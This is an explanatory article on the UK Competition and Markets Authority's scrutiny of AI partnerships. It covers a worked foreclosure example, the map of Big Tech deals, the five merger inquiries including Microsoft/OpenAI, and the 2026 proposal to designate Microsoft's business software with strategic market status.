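A business that downloads an open model may still rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google to run it, and its customers may do most of their work in those companies' software. These companies also have partnerships with model developers. The CMA's initial report cited Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's with Anthropic as examples.

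Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's with Anthropic both combine money with cloud computing. Microsoft put a further $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, and by April 2024 its Azure platform was the only outside service offering OpenAI's models. Google supplied Anthropic with computing power and also competed with it, since both sold closed models.

### When shutting out a rival pays

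One danger of such partnerships is foreclosure, where a firm shuts out rivals by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers. A company that owns a model may license it to firms whose applications compete with its own. The CMA reasoned in 2023 that such a company gains from foreclosure when monopolising the downstream market would be more profitable than licensing the model.

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the CMA. A developer sells a writing assistant that runs on its own closed model, and it also licenses the model to the only other firm selling one.

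| Developer's choice | Profit from its assistant | Licence fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses the model | £40m | £25m | £65m |
| Refuses, and the rival has no other model | £90m | – | £90m |
| Refuses, and the rival switches to an equally good open model | £40m | – | £40m |
| Refuses, and the rival switches to a weaker open model | £55m | – | £55m |

If the developer refuses and the rival has no other model, the rival goes out of business and the developer makes £25 million more than before. A good open model removes that gain, because the rival keeps its customers and the developer only loses its fees. Even a weaker open model can make refusing unprofitable. The developer gives up £25 million in fees by refusing, so it has to gain more than that, or over half of the £50 million a monopoly would bring, from the customers the rival loses.

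However, an open model also gives the rival a reason to demand a lower fee, and with a lower fee the developer gives up less by refusing to license. If the fee fell to £10 million, the developer would earn £50 million in total by licensing but £55 million by refusing, even though the rival could switch to the weaker open model.

The example also assumes that the rival can rent computing power and reach its customers. If the developer's partner owns the cloud service, or the word processor in which people use the assistant, the partner can deny the rival access to it, even if the rival can download another model's weights.

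### The map of partnerships

In its technical update report, the CMA identified more than 90 partnerships and investments since 2019 involving six companies it called GAMMAN: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia. Their partners were firms that develop foundation models, use them in products, or supply data and tools.

The CMA used public sources to map the largest firms' partnerships and investments. It counted a relationship as a partnership if either firm had publicly called it a "partnership" or "collaboration", and as an investment if one firm had put in cash. Credits for computing power did not count as investment. The CMA left out several of Apple's AI investments because it could not confirm that they concerned foundation models, and it said that the map was not exhaustive.

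The deals took several forms.

| Form | What a partner gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Access to chips or supercomputers | Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Anthropic |
| Data | Access to the other firm's data | Meta and Shutterstock; Google and Reddit |
| Distribution | A place for its models, tools or hardware on a large firm's platform | Google and Mistral; Amazon and Cohere |
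| Start-up programme | Funding, computing power and coaching | Meta, Hugging Face and Scaleway |
| Investment | Cash, sometimes with computing credits | Funding rounds for Runway and Inflection |

Most of the deals did not appear to give the large company a stake of 50% or more, and in none did it buy the whole partner. The CMA often found that several of the six companies had ties to the same partner. Google and Nvidia had both invested in Runway, which makes video models, and Microsoft and Nvidia had both invested in Inflection, which made a chatbot. Having two large backers may make a start-up less dependent on either, but it may also give the backers a reason to compete less with each other.

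Like the CMA's count of models, the partnership total gives every entry the same weight. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, worth billions of dollars, and its agreement to offer Meta's Llama 2 on Azure each count once. The total also depends on how companies word their press releases, and "partnership" can mean little more than a supply contract.

Some of these deals helped spread open models. Amazon's Bedrock platform offered Llama 2 and two of Mistral's open models alongside closed ones such as Claude 3. Google's platform had more than 130 models, including Llama 2 and Falcon. Developers of open models can reach many businesses this way. The CMA noted that the platforms were still fairly new and might in future give the cloud companies that own them control over distribution.

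The map shows that the six companies had links throughout the industry, but it does not show that any of these links harmed competition. To establish harm, the CMA would have to know the terms of each deal, who else could have supplied the partner, and what the partner would have done without the deal.

### The three risks

The CMA named three connected risks to competition. One was that companies controlling computing power, data or expertise might restrict access to them, either to stop others from building competitive models or to protect older businesses such as search and office software. Some of these inputs were scarce in 2024. The press reported waits of up to a year for Nvidia's H100 chip, and OpenAI had reportedly offered $10 million pay packages to attract researchers from Google.

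Another risk was that powerful companies might use their existing products to steer customers towards particular models. A company that controls a phone operating system, a search engine or office software can favour its own model, or a partner's, by pre-installing it, bundling it or integrating it better. The CMA's examples included Copilot, the assistant Microsoft had built into Office, Windows and Bing using its own models and OpenAI's.

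The remaining risk was that partnerships could strengthen or extend market power along the supply chain. The CMA thought the largest companies might have the ability and incentive to shape AI markets in their own interests, because they hold important inputs and routes to customers, and because AI could disrupt businesses they already dominate. It added that some markets could tip towards one or a few suppliers, for example if a service improves as more people use it.

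Open models reduce some of these risks more than others. A firm that starts from published weights is less exposed to a company that restricts computing power or data. But open weights do little to help a firm reach customers, since a free model that writes as well as Copilot is not built into Word as Copilot is.

The CMA also conceded that partnerships can help competition. It wrote that they "may be an essential ingredient for the success of independent developers" and that each "must be assessed on its individual facts and merits". Training a leading model costs so much that some challengers might never have reached the market without a large backer. The number of deals is therefore weak evidence of a problem, because it does not distinguish deals that funded a challenger from deals that neutralised one.

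To decide which partnerships deserved more concern, the CMA proposed looking at four factors:

- whether either partner has power over an important input;
- whether the models are highly capable;
- whether either partner has power in markets where firms use the models;
- whether either partner gains influence over the other's decisions.

Public information suggests that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI met the first three. Establishing how much influence Microsoft had took a merger inquiry.

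### The five merger inquiries

In a merger inquiry, the CMA can examine a deal's actual terms. In 2024, a deal had to meet two tests to qualify as a relevant merger situation. One test required a firm to gain at least material influence over the other, or to move from material influence to a higher level of control. The next level is de facto control, where a firm can in practice determine the other's policy without owning most of its shares.

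In addition, either the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million, or the deal had to create or increase a combined share of at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service.

The CMA said in April 2024 that it was stepping up its use of merger control, partly to clarify which partnerships qualified for merger review. It suspected that firms had structured some deals to avoid review. It decided five cases over the following year.

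| Deal | Decision | Question that settled the case | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Did Microsoft gain material influence? | No | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft/Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Was there a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition? | No | Cleared on its merits |
| Amazon/Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Did the deal meet the turnover or share-of-supply test? | No | Outside merger control |
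| Alphabet/Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did Google's parent company gain material influence? | No | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Did Microsoft move from material influence to de facto control? | No | Outside merger control |

Inflection was the only case in which the CMA assessed the effect on competition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and obtained a licence to its technology. Microsoft did not buy the company, but the CMA still treated the deal as a merger because the team and its know-how had passed to Microsoft. A company that hires a developer's staff instead of buying its shares may therefore still face a merger review.

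The CMA cleared the deal after an initial investigation because Inflection was a weak competitor whose chatbot had few UK users. That is good evidence that the deal did little harm, but very little can be inferred from it about partnerships with stronger developers.

In the other four decisions, the CMA did not assess whether competition suffers. In the Amazon case, Anthropic's UK business was too small for the deal to qualify for merger review, so the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic has since become one of the leading developers, and a similar deal signed today might well qualify.

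The OpenAI inquiry took the longest, from December 2023 to March 2025. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. By the time of the decision, OpenAI had also become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The finding about 2019 supports part of the CMA's concern, since one of the largest technology companies did have influence over the best-known developer. However, the CMA could not use merger law to examine how that influence affected competition.

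The Mistral case is the most relevant to open models, because Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. Microsoft invested only about $16 million, but under the partnership Mistral offered a new closed model, Mistral Large, first on Azure. The CMA's decision did not settle whether this was the start of a move away from open releases, since it concerned only Microsoft's influence. Mistral has continued to publish weights.

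### The case against Microsoft's business software

The digital markets regime does not depend on a merger, so the CMA can use it to deal with conduct such as bundling. In March 2026 the CMA turned to productivity software, one of the areas it had named in 2024. Its *Actions on cloud and business software* cited wider concerns about Microsoft's position and pointed to the AI assistants and agents being built into familiar software.

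The CMA opened a formal investigation on 14 May 2026 into whether Microsoft should have strategic market status. On 16 October it proposed to designate the company. Microsoft would be the third company to receive this status, after Google and Apple (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*).

The proposal covers five activities: PC operating systems, productivity suites, security software, server operating systems and relational databases. More than a million UK businesses and public bodies use these products, according to Salvador (2026), in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*. The proposal does not treat foundation models as a separate activity, but the CMA plans further work that covers AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the CMA will look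 at whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other suppliers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and told the press that all its products, including Copilot, work alongside competing services. In its earlier response to the investigation, it also argued that the five activities do not form a single "ecosystem", because each has different customers and competitors and many organisations mix suppliers. This objection matters for AI because the CMA is partly concerned that Microsoft can use its strength in established software to win customers for Copilot.

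The consultation closed on 13 November, and on 2 December the CMA published what it labelled an outcome. In a single sentence in *Proposed decision* (2026), the CMA promises to consider the responses before making a final decision by 13 February 2027. The outcome leaves Microsoft's status undecided and does not mention AI.

The CMA published the responses on the same day. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that Google supported designation, while Microsoft argued that the scope was too broad and that commercial success does not prove entrenched market power. Google sells competing office software and cloud services, so its interest in the result is as clear as Microsoft's.

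Designation would allow the CMA to impose conduct requirements on Microsoft, but would not itself find the company guilty of anything or change its contracts. The law firm Macfarlanes describes these requirements as "bespoke legal obligations" in *Getting down to business*. Each requirement would need its own process, so any rule about Copilot is still some way off.

The CMA is also gathering evidence that its review of foundation models lacked. According to its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), the CMA planned to send formal information notices to Microsoft and other firms. It also appointed Jigsaw Research to study how UK customers choose business software, what alternatives they have and whether they can switch. Regulators ask these questions when they define a market, though this research covers office software rather than models.

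The CMA is addressing the supply of computing power separately. Its cloud market investigation, which ended in July 2025, found that Microsoft's software licensing reduced competition in cloud services, EconoTimes reports. Amazon and Microsoft have since taken steps to lower the fees they charge customers for moving data out of their clouds. In October 2026 the CMA said that further action could improve choice (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Cheaper switching should be especially useful to firms that run open models, because they can move the weights to any cloud with suitable chips.

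Requiring Microsoft to let other assistants work properly inside Word and Excel could help open models more than anything the CMA achieved through merger control. A small firm could build an assistant on downloaded weights and offer it in the programs office workers already use. Google and Anthropic could offer their closed models there too, so the small firm would still have to compete with them on quality and price.
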